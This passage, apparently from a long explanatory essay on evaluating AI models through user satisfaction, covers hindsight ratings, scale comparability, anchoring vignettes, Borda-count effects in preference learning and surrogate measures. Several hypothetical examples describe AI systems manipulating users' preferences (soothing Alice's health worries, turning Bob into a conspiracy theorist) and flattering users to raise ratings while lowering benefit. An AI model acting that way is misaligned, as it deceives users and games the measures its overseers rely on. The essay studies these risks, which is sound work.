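A user's life would often have changed even without the conversation. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among those who responded a month later, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 points in a control group.

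If the two groups were otherwise alike, the session accounts for only 2.58 points, about a quarter of the improvement. A user knows only that she felt terrible, talked to a chatbot and now feels much better, so she may sincerely credit it with all ten points. The chatbot's advantage had also been larger after a week, so the answer depends partly on when researchers ask.

The longer researchers wait, the fewer people reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot app Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) completed the second survey, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. If 70% of those 439 had said they were satisfied, the share among all the original users could have been anywhere from 26% (if everyone who dropped out was dissatisfied) to 89% (if they were all satisfied). The researchers used a statistical correction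 for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by running an A/B test and comparing how the groups are doing months later, without asking anyone how much credit the chatbot deserved.

### When the model changes what people want

Hindsight ratings correct a user's mistaken beliefs about what happened, but they don't help if the model has changed her values. The definitions in *RLHS* treat the customer's preferences as fixed. This is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television, but less so for someone who talks to an AI companion every evening for a year. The study of emotional support described earlier showed that a few minutes with an AI can change what people say they would choose next time.

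*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling truly satisfied. She might give the assistant five stars even if she knew everything it had done, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

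Standard models of decision-making use a single function to score outcomes. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function change with the person's state of mind, and let the AI influence that state. In another of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At the start he dislikes them, and each round of them scores −100. After one round he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and each round then scores 100. The table adds up the scores over ten rounds. For Bob as he was at the start, a round without conspiracy theories scores zero.

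| Who judges | Ten rounds of conspiracy theories | Ten rounds without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is during each round | 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

The version of Bob who gives a hindsight rating is the one who most approves of what the system did to him, so asking him later or telling him more about the outcome won't necessarily help.

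Asking later can either help or hurt. If Bob judges each round as it happens, influencing him is worthwhile only from the third round on, so training over a longer period can encourage manipulation. But clickbait looks good only over a short period, because people enjoy it at first and then lose trust in the site, which a later rating would reflect.

The numbers also can't show whether the influence was bad. Suppose the system had taught Bob to enjoy exercise. He might have hated the first session and loved the rest, which would give the same scores.

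### Which self should judge?

One way to prevent manipulation is to follow the preferences a person had at the start. Alice's assistant would then keep refusing to order junk food. But people often change their minds for good reasons, and this approach would ignore those changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user, Charlie, initially wants. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

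People can also be wrong about what they will want later. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

Derek's later self has more experience, which is a good reason to listen to it. If he says after two years that poetry was a mistake, he knows something he couldn't have known when he started. Bob's later self has more experience too, but his later approval is worth much less because the system produced it.

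An idealised self would have the relevant facts and be free of improper influence. This standard comes closest to the idea of genuine satisfaction, but someone has to decide what counts as improper. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing one privileged set of preferences is a moral judgement, which the developer can't settle mathematically. Pursuing those preferences can also cause the person to stop holding them. Even if Derek's original ambition were the ideal one, serving it would turn him into someone who doesn't share it.

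Another option is to use the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. Researchers could estimate these for a group by randomly asking some people to wait before using the model. This would help show how much of the later approval came from using it. But by this standard, a good tutor would get no credit for teaching a student to love mathematics, because without the tutor the student would still find it boring.

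Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find problems with all of them. Their most cautious proposal lets the AI act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. This protects Bob, but people's possible selves often disagree so much that the AI could do nothing. The researchers suggest this might be a reason to reconsider building the system. That seems sensible for a chatbot that spreads conspiracy theories, but too strict for one that helps people decide whether to have children, because some possible version of almost anyone would object whichever answer it gave.

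Developers could also ask people in advance how they would feel about being changed. Before someone starts using a companion app, the company could ask whether she would mind if, a year later, she preferred talking to the app over seeing her friends. If she says she wouldn't, and is still happy with the app a year later, her approval is fairly good evidence. If she says she would mind, but a year later says she is delighted, the company needs to find out what changed her mind. She may have realised that her friends treated her badly, or the app may have spent the year telling her that nobody else understood her.

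## Can satisfaction scores be compared and added up across people?

Imagine that the airline's agent averages 4.0 stars from British customers and 3.5 from Dutch ones. The agent may be serving Dutch customers worse, perhaps because its Dutch is clumsy. Or they may be just as satisfied and keep five stars for something exceptional. A simple model separates the two explanations. For a person in group g:

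rating = a_g + b_g × satisfaction + error

The intercept a_g shifts all of a group's ratings up or down, and the slope b_g is how many points each extra unit of satisfaction adds. Measurement invariance means both are the same in every group, so equally satisfied people give the same rating on average.

If both groups have a satisfaction of 4 and a slope of 1, but the intercept is 0 for the British and −0.5 for the Dutch, their average ratings will be 4.0 and 3.5. Even if the Dutch customers were more satisfied, at 4.3, their average rating would be 3.8 and they would still look less satisfied. A difference in slopes distorts comparisons of changes. In a group with a slope of 0.5, a one-point rise in satisfaction raises the average rating by only half a point.

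Different intercepts matter less when a developer compares two versions of the agent within one group, because the same intercept applies to both. But they can make the overall average misleading if the mix of customers changes. With equal numbers of customers from each country, the airline's average is 3.75. If the airline expands in the Netherlands until 80% of its customers are Dutch, the average falls to 3.6, even though nobody has become less satisfied.

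### Testing whether groups use a scale alike

Researchers usually test for invariance with several questions at once, assuming that one underlying level of satisfaction drives a person's answers to all of them. They first require only that the same questions belong together in every group (configural invariance), then that the slopes are equal (metric invariance), and then that the intercepts are equal too (scalar invariance). If adding a requirement makes the statistical model fit the answers clearly worse, the groups differ in that respect. Researchers need all three kinds of invariance to compare averages across groups.

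A statistical test of whether two groups use a survey's rating scale in the same way works well when one question is out of line. If Dutch and British customers answer three questions alike, but the Dutch score half a point lower on "I was delighted with the service", the test will flag that question. If the Dutch mark every question down by half a point, the test will not detect it, because the answers would be the same if they were really less satisfied.

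*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar circularity in methods that check each question against the average of the others. These methods treat the other questions as sound when checking one, even though each of those questions also has to be checked.

The resulting errors can be large. King and colleagues quote Amartya Sen's example of Kerala, which has the highest literacy and longest lives of any Indian state but also the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, which has poor schools and hospitals, has one of the lowest rates. The United States would be less healthy than either state if judged by what people report.

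### Asking everyone about the same cases

A measurement needs a fixed point, or anchor. *Anchoring Vignettes (2009)*, a guide to the method that King and colleagues developed, gives the example of using public records to check whether people who say they voted actually did. No public record shows how satisfied somebody was, so King and colleagues create an anchor by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people.

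They tested this by asking people how much say they have in government. Respondents rated their own say, then that of five characters who all lacked clean drinking water. Alison, for example, supports an opposition candidate who is likely to win and has promised to fix the problem. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". Everyone reads about the same characters, so differences in how people rate them should reflect differences in how they use the scale.

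King and colleagues gave these questions to 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002, soon after Mexican voters had removed their long-ruling party in a free election. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans did. The order reversed when King and colleagues recorded where people placed themselves relative to the characters. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than Moses's.

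In a simplified version of the correction, each person has their own intercept and slope. Two described cases are enough to find both. If we define the worse case as 0 and the better one as 1, then:

corrected score = (own rating − rating of worse case) / (rating of better case − rating of worse case)

Two airline customers might rate their own chats out of 10, along with two described chats, one that went badly and one that went well. The first gives her own chat 8, the bad one 5 and the good one 10. Her own chat is 3 points above the bad one, and the good one is 5 points above it, so her corrected score is 3/5, or 0.6. The second gives his own chat 6, the bad one 2 and the good one 7, so his corrected score is 4/5, or 0.8. He gave his own chat the lower rating but seems to have been more satisfied.

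The correction assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the described cases as for themselves (response consistency), and that everyone sees the same level in each case, apart from random error (vignette equivalence). *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions using answers to health questions from 52,388 people in ten countries. The results for response consistency were encouraging, but vignette equivalence was substantially violated because people from different countries and social classes understood the cases differently.

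Vignette equivalence may be even harder to achieve for satisfaction. If a described customer gets her refund in ten days, a respondent used to waiting six weeks may rate the case highly because he would be satisfied with it. The correction would treat his high rating as a generous use of the scale and remove a real difference. The airline could reduce this problem by describing the customer's reaction as well as the service, such as by adding that she had expected a longer wait and recommended the airline to a friend. It could show the cases to only a random sample of respondents, which is enough for King and colleagues' full statistical model to estimate the correction.

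### The gaps between the answers

An average could mislead even if everyone used the scale in the same way, because the steps on the scale may not be equal. *The comparability of subjective scales*, from the Happier Lives Institute, treats these as two separate assumptions. Ratings show that "high" is better than "middle", but not by how much.

Suppose customers rate two models as low, middle or high. Model A gets 20% low, 60% middle and 20% high. Model B divides opinion more, with 35% low, 25% middle and 40% high. Which model scores higher on average depends on the numbers the developer assigns to the answers.

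| Scores for low, middle and high | Model A's average | Model B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 1, 2.5 and 3 | 2.30 | 2.175 |

If the middle answer is worth m, A averages 0.8 + 0.6m and B averages 1.55 + 0.25m. The averages are equal when m is about 2.14, and A's is higher for any larger m.

A developer can check for this risk without assigning numbers to the answers, by comparing the share of customers at or above each level. Model A has more customers at middle or above (80% against 65%), but B has more at high (40% against 20%). When each model leads at one cut-off, some scorings will favour A and others B. If B led at both, no scoring that kept the answers in order could put A ahead.

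In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem threatens most comparisons of average happiness. Economists often assume that happiness follows a normal distribution and estimate each group's average from its answers. But rescaling can reverse the ranking of those averages unless the groups have exactly equal variances. For instance, suppose satisfaction with A has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, while satisfaction with B has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing every value with its exponential stretches the top of the scale but keeps everyone in the same order. The averages become exp(0.1 + 1²/2), or 1.8, for A and exp(1.5²/2), or 3.1, for B, so B now ranks higher.

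Ratings alone can't show which version is right. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations they considered plausible. They also tested the assumption that different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

### How often would the order really change?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, replied with evidence about what people do after giving a rating. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for decades. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the chance of leaving rises in proportion to real dissatisfaction, then a fall from 8 to 7 seems to mean about as much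 as a fall from 4 to 3. According to INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser didn't know whether the pattern differs by sex or age, or holds in poorer countries.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unequal the steps are. They defined a cost that is 0 when all the gaps between answers are equal and 1 when a single gap contains the whole difference:

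cost = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

Kaiser and Lepinteur then estimated this cost for scales from 0 to 10 by surveying 1,268 people in the UK. They told half of the respondents to treat a life-satisfaction scale as evenly spaced and compared their answers with the other half's. They also compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the real figures, and asked people to show the gaps between points on the scale with sliders. The estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The methods gave different results for which gaps were wider, but none showed very uneven steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore treat a cost of up to 0.15 as plausible.

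They applied this limit to 28,513 estimates from 72 published papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates could change direction under some rescoring, but only 18% could under a plausible rescoring. Plausible rescoring reversed almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, had also found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

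This is a good answer to the claim that happiness research is worthless, but it doesn't establish that model B is ahead. Scoring the answers 1, 2.5 and 3 has a cost of 0.5, which looks far-fetched, but scoring the middle answer 2.14, which produces a tie, has a cost of only 0.14. The limit comes from longer scales, so it's a rough guide for a three-point one. Kaiser and Lepinteur suggest a variant of the formula for scales of other lengths, which gives lower costs of 0.10 and almost 0.

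Statistical significance may also be a weaker safeguard for developers than for economists. With 10,000 ratings of each model, B's lead of 0.05 would be more than four standard errors from zero, but a slight change in the spacing between scale points would erase it. A company with millions of ratings can find significant differences that are just as sensitive to spacing, so it should also compare the shares at each cut-off.

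The relative size of effects is less certain than their direction. In ordinary comparisons between people, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unemployment had about 2.4 times the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income, in the opposite direction. Plausible ways of rescoring the answers gave ratios from 1.3 to 3.3. The airline might be able to show that faster refunds and shorter chats both raise satisfaction, but it would need far more evidence to claim that refunds matter twice as much.

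### A small gain for most, a large loss for the rest

Preference votes don't need equal steps, and harsh raters count the same as generous ones. But votes leave out how much people care.

Imagine that 60% of users would gain 1 point of satisfaction if a developer replaced option Y with option X, while the other 40% would lose 3. X wins the vote, although the average change is:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

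If the losers lost only 0.3 each, the votes would be identical and the average change would be +0.48, so a developer who sees only the votes can't tell these cases apart. The averages differ, but using them requires one person's point to be worth about as much as another's, which brings back all the problems with scales. Even with perfect measurement, adding up gains and losses is a moral choice. Some people would reject X because of how much the minority would lose, even if the average change were slightly positive.

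*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when developers train a reward model on such votes, using the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which go to low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who need the money.

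The reward model is given the request and the reply but not the student's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model. It can be the voter's identity, the instructions an annotator followed, or even a passing mood.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's votes, ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of votes it would win against the alternatives.

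The rule can reject a reply that a majority prefers to every other. In this invented example, 60% of users like a brief reply best, then a detailed one, then a rambling one. The other 40% like the detailed reply best, then the rambling one, then the brief one.

| Reply | Against brief | Against detailed | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
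| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score the detailed reply highest, although 60% of users prefer the brief one. If the developer had left out the rambling reply, the brief one would have won, even though nobody prefers the rambling reply to the detailed one. The outcome therefore depends partly on which replies the developer happens to include in the comparisons.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the users who like brevity pretend to prefer the rambling reply to the detailed one, the detailed reply's average falls to 40% and the brief one wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this when the replies differ in length, but they might when the question is political.

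Borda count can give reasonable results. The detailed reply, for example, may be a sensible compromise because it's nobody's last choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that preference learning ranks replies by average benefit when people's differences act like the same random noise on every reply. But Borda count goes wrong when one reply matters enormously to a few people, as in the grant case. It in effect replaces the value a person puts on a reply with its percentile among all the replies that person might get, so a life-changing answer can't count for much more than a mildly preferred one. No other method can fully solve this using votes alone, because votes don't record how much each person cares.

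The proof assumes unlimited votes, spread evenly over all pairs of replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write countless replies and keeps changing as developers collect more votes. The theorem is more useful as a warning about which way training tends to push models than as a prediction of what a particular model will do.

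### Estimating a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of values for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, each reply has an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model learns both from the votes:

probability that A beats B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the standardised gap into a probability. A large σ suggests that people disagree about the reply, or that factors outside the model affect their votes.

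To test this, they used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied to each pair. It attributed 89% of the variation in value to the text of the replies when trained on the helpfulness judgments alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness judgments alone, and 53% when trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data indicates that the method detected the missing information.

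They then used the distributions to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each reply at the 1st percentile of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one 25.1% of the time, and the better of two cautious versions did so 13.4% of the time. That cautious version was only slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness questions, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

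Two sets of instructions produced the disagreement in this test, a cleaner split than most differences between people. Caution could also backfire in the paper's own example. If information about the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else, including it has an average value of +1.2. The cautious rule would still leave it out, because the lowest value of including it is −1 and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Because a rule that protects minorities from rare harms may also deny them rare benefits, a developer should find out who disagrees and why before deciding how to use the distribution.

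### What large samples show

To find out who disagrees, researchers need to know something about the people giving the ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to collect this information. It covers 1,500 people from a range of countries, including samples chosen to represent the populations of the UK and the US. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. An anonymous ID links each later rating to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can see whether a low score came from someone who rates everything low. Its researchers sought conversations about values and controversies, where they expected people from different cultures to disagree, and gave participants no rules about what a good answer was.

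*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a much larger study, HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants in the UK and the US. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities. The study covered 28 models. The researchers balanced recruitment across groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match each country's census.

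Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but not in every group. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

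Some of this movement must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a few votes could move them several places. But chance should have affected the rankings by ethnic and political group too, and those moved about half as much, so the difference by age is probably real.

It is less clear why Magistral did better with younger people. Participants chose their own topics, and younger and older people may have asked about different things. Magistral might be better at the questions young people ask, or young people might like its style on any question. Petrova and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by having both groups judge the same conversations.

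Ties are also hard to interpret. People aged 55 and over chose an overall tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. Petrova and colleagues read this as indecision, but older people may need a bigger difference before they name a winner, which would be another failure of measurement invariance. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties. Conversations about topics like recipes or football rarely give people a reason to judge a model's ethics, so an average over such votes is weak evidence of whether they would trust it with something serious.

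The study's statistical model adds up separate adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics. Estimates for small groups can therefore draw on data from large ones, but the model would miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. The census weights produce a ranking for the whole population, which may not suit a company whose users are mostly students. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to such samples, though the company has published the data for others to check.

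HUMAINE covers only two English-speaking countries, so it can't show how much culture matters. It offers little help to a developer who wants to know whether a score means the same thing in Lagos as in London.

### Personal measures and a common standard

If people want different things, a developer could stop looking for a single best answer. In the earlier example, X gave 60% of users 1 point and cost the rest 3. Giving each group its preferred option would produce an average gain of 0.6 over giving everyone Y. But the developer has to know which users are which. If it misjudges a share e of each group, the average gain is:

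0.6(1 − e) − 1.2e = 0.6 − 1.8e

This is positive only if the developer misjudges fewer than a third of users. That may be easy for the length of replies, since people can say what they want. It's harder when the developer has to guess from past behaviour. The best method in the personalised benchmark described earlier had a correlation of only 0.36 with people's ratings.

Personal measures also make it harder to see who is badly served. A developer might correct for harshness by subtracting each person's usual rating from their latest one. Everyone's corrected scores would then average zero over time. If the agent had always failed customers who write in Dutch, their scores would look the same as anyone else's, because the correction removes consistently low ratings whether they come from harshness or from bad service. People used to poor service could even score above zero when it improves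 slightly.

A common standard reveals such gaps, but someone has to choose it, and if it is based on what most users like, a minority's tastes will count as errors. Having customers rate a few shared conversations alongside their own partly avoids this problem. The airline can then adjust for how each person uses the scale and still compare groups, as long as those groups understand the shared conversations in the same way.

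It also matters what a developer personalises. The airline can safely give one customer two-line replies and explain every step to another. But its agent should admit that it hasn't filed a refund even to a customer who prefers good news. The airline can test this with the same database check for everyone, then compare the agent's failure rates with Dutch and British customers directly, without relying on star ratings.

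## How can a measure be tested before it is trusted in a new setting?

The airline can see within ten days whether it has paid a refund, but other benefits take longer to appear. A student may not know until her exam whether an AI tutor taught her anything, and a developer choosing between two tutors this month can't wait that long. The developer needs a quick measure, such as a satisfaction rating, and some reason to believe that the higher-rated tutor teaches better.

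Medical researchers have the same problem. It can take years to see whether a cancer drug helps people live longer, so trials often measure tumour size instead. A quick measure that stands in for a slow outcome is called a surrogate.

### The Prentice criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Once we know a person's surrogate result, knowing which treatment she received should tell us nothing more about her outcome. With S for the surrogate, Y for the outcome and W for the treatment:

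P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

For the airline, the treatment is the version of the agent, the surrogate is the star rating, and the outcome is whether the customer gets her refund. The rating fails the test if, say, 95% of customers who gave the old agent five stars got their refunds, but only 60% of those who gave the new agent five stars did.

A surrogate can fail because the treatment affects the outcome without affecting the surrogate, for example when a new agent forgets to file refunds and customers don't notice. It can also fail because something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Patient customers might give higher ratings and also chase the airline until it pays. Ratings would then predict refunds, but a change that raised ratings wouldn't lead to more refunds. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns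 that such a hidden common cause can mislead a company into a change that raises engagement now but drives users away later.

*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, lists four things that researchers check in practice. The treatment should improve the outcome, it should improve the surrogate, the surrogate and outcome should be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome should no longer be statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. The last check is easy to pass in a small trial, which may miss a real effect. But Prentice's criterion is very demanding if taken literally, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic. These checks also require outcome data, so a developer can't use them to find out in advance whether a surrogate will work for a new version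 of a model.

### A perfect correlation can give the wrong answer

Suppose that two simple formulas describe every user of a model:

satisfaction = quality + flattery

benefit = quality

As long as flattery is constant, satisfaction predicts benefit perfectly. The developer then builds a new model with quality down by 0.5 and flattery up by 1:

change in satisfaction = −0.5 + 1 = +0.5

change in benefit = −0.5

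Users of the new model are more satisfied than users of the old one, but worse off. Collecting more ratings wouldn't reveal the problem. If the new model flatters everyone equally, satisfaction and benefit are still perfectly correlated among its users, just as they were among the old model's. If the developer combines equal numbers of users from both models, the correlation falls only to 0.88, assuming that quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. That correlation would look excellent in a validation study, yet a developer who chose between the models by their ratings would choose the wrong one.

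The correlation is high because each model helps some users much more than others, and the ratings reflect this. But the developer wants to know what happens when the model changes, and even a million ratings of a single version include no example of a change. An experiment that randomly assigns people to two versions provides one example, with one effect on satisfaction and one on benefit.

The developer can therefore learn more by checking whether the two effects agree across many experiments. If changes in quality and flattery are independent of each other, the correlation between the effects is:

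correlation of effects = 1 / √(1 + Var(change in flattery) / Var(change in quality))

Agreement between a measure and quality across past experiments is strong evidence only for updates that resemble the past ones. Suppose a satisfaction score is the sum of quality and flattery, which change independently. If past updates mostly fixed bugs, so that changes in flattery had a standard deviation a fifth as large as changes in quality, the correlation between changes in the score and changes in quality is 0.98. If the developer starts redesigning the model's personality, and changes in flattery now have twice the standard deviation of changes in quality, the correlation drops to 0.45.

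### Combining several quick measures

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction of the outcome. They use two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has early results but no long-term outcomes yet. The other comes from older records that include both, but not who received the treatment. The researcher uses the older records to learn how early results predict the outcome, then compares the average prediction for the experiment's two groups. In the linear case:

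estimated effect on outcome = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

Suppose that in older records each extra star predicts 4 more exam points and each extra quiz mark predicts 2. A new tutor that raises ratings by half a star and quiz scores by one mark would then add an estimated 4 points to exam results.

This works under three assumptions. The experiment's two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must together satisfy the Prentice criterion, and they must predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records. Athey and colleagues prove that these two sets of data can't show whether the assumptions hold, so a developer has to wait for the outcomes of at least some experiments to check them.

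"The Surrogate Index" tested a method for estimating long-term effects from early results, using data from a job training programme in California. The test hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to recover them from Riverside's early results and records from three other sites. Six quarters of early results were enough to get close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. For average employment, the estimate also had a standard error 35% smaller than an estimate based on the actual long-term outcomes. But early employment is an unusually good surrogate for later employment, since it is the same thing measured sooner.

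Athey and colleagues suggest that using several measures can protect against misleading ones. Clicks on informative adverts may predict purchases, for instance, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Also measuring how long people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

More measures won't necessarily help with flattery, though. Suppose the developer has satisfaction ratings and a slightly inaccurate check of quality. If flattery was constant in older records and the ratings predicted benefit perfectly, a regression on those records would give the ratings all the weight. When flattery increases, the combined index would be exactly as wrong as the ratings alone. The regression can give the check weight only if flattery varied in the older records.

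### Lessons from online experiments

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict the 63-day effects of 1,098 product changes at Netflix. They report that the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the real 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% also qualified for launch on the real results. Netflix would have launched 65% of all the changes that qualified on the real results if it had relied on the predictions.

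The 95% agreement is not very impressive, because about 79% of the real results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The figures also seem inconsistent. About 86.5% of the predictions showed no significant effect, compared with 79% of the results, so the two could have agreed on at most 92.5% of the changes. The surrogate was also an early reading of the outcome itself, since the first 14 days counted towards the 63-day average, and predicting an outcome this way is much easier than predicting benefit from satisfaction.

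A developer with many past experiments can also use them to choose between measures. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies across experiments, and noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new experiment. The best proxy therefore depends on the experiment's size, as this invented example shows.

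| Measure | r | Noise / signal in a small experiment | Quality in the small experiment | Quality with 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Follow-up survey | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

The survey is better aligned with the outcome, but in a small experiment it is too noisy to beat the rating.

The correlation r is easy to overestimate because the same users usually supply both measurements. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic people, both its ratings and its long-term results will look better even if the two versions are identical. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, but its settings imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the measured effects. They correct for this with a statistical model. A simpler remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure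 the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. Their combined proxy had a quality of 0.302 on held-out experiments, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single measure. The improvement is modest and depends on new experiments coming from the same population as past ones. To meet this requirement when choosing a new proxy, Netflix used 123 past experiments selected for their similarity to the ones it was planning, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

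*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared their experience. They largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but the exceptions included changes to how a platform judges the quality of its content. For example, Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery from an AI model might work similarly, so the general finding isn't very reassuring for satisfaction ratings.

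The experts also generally agreed that surrogates work well only among experiments of the same kind. A formula learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. One participant explained that if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team could exploit this by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day 7 activity with no lasting benefit. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

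### Uses with AI models

Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared many versions of an AI assistant to check whether their effects on satisfaction match their effects on people's long-term benefit.

The closest attempt may be *Causal Judge Evaluation*, in which Landesberg and Narayan (2025) applied the idea of a surrogate index to LLM judges. They had a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, score the replies of five chatbot configurations to 4,961 prompts. They then calibrated those scores using scores from GPT-5, a more expensive model, for a small sample of the replies. On average, the calibrated scores put 94% of pairs of configurations in the right order, compared with 91% for the raw scores.

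Landesberg and Narayan's more useful contribution is an audit of each new configuration, in which the developer collects a few expensive scores and checks whether the average prediction error is zero. Three configurations passed. A fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful, failed because the corrected scores overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit would also catch the flattering model in the earlier example, because ratings would predict a benefit of +0.5 but the measured benefit would be −0.5, an error of −1.

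In this study, however, GPT-5's judgments were used as the outcome. If both judges rated flattery highly, a flattering model could pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest using people's judgments or business results in practice, with about 50 to 200 checks for each configuration. That may be too few, because a configuration could still pass with an error large enough to reverse a close comparison. If the outcome is yes or no and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, the margin of error is 6 percentage points with 200 checks and 12 with 50.

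Some developers try to save time by running experiments on simulated users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that this adds another surrogate, because the simulated reactions have to match people's short-term reactions, which have to predict the long-term outcome. If each link had a correlation of 0.7 and nothing else connected the simulated reactions to the long-term outcome, their correlation would be only 0.49.

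### When the task changes

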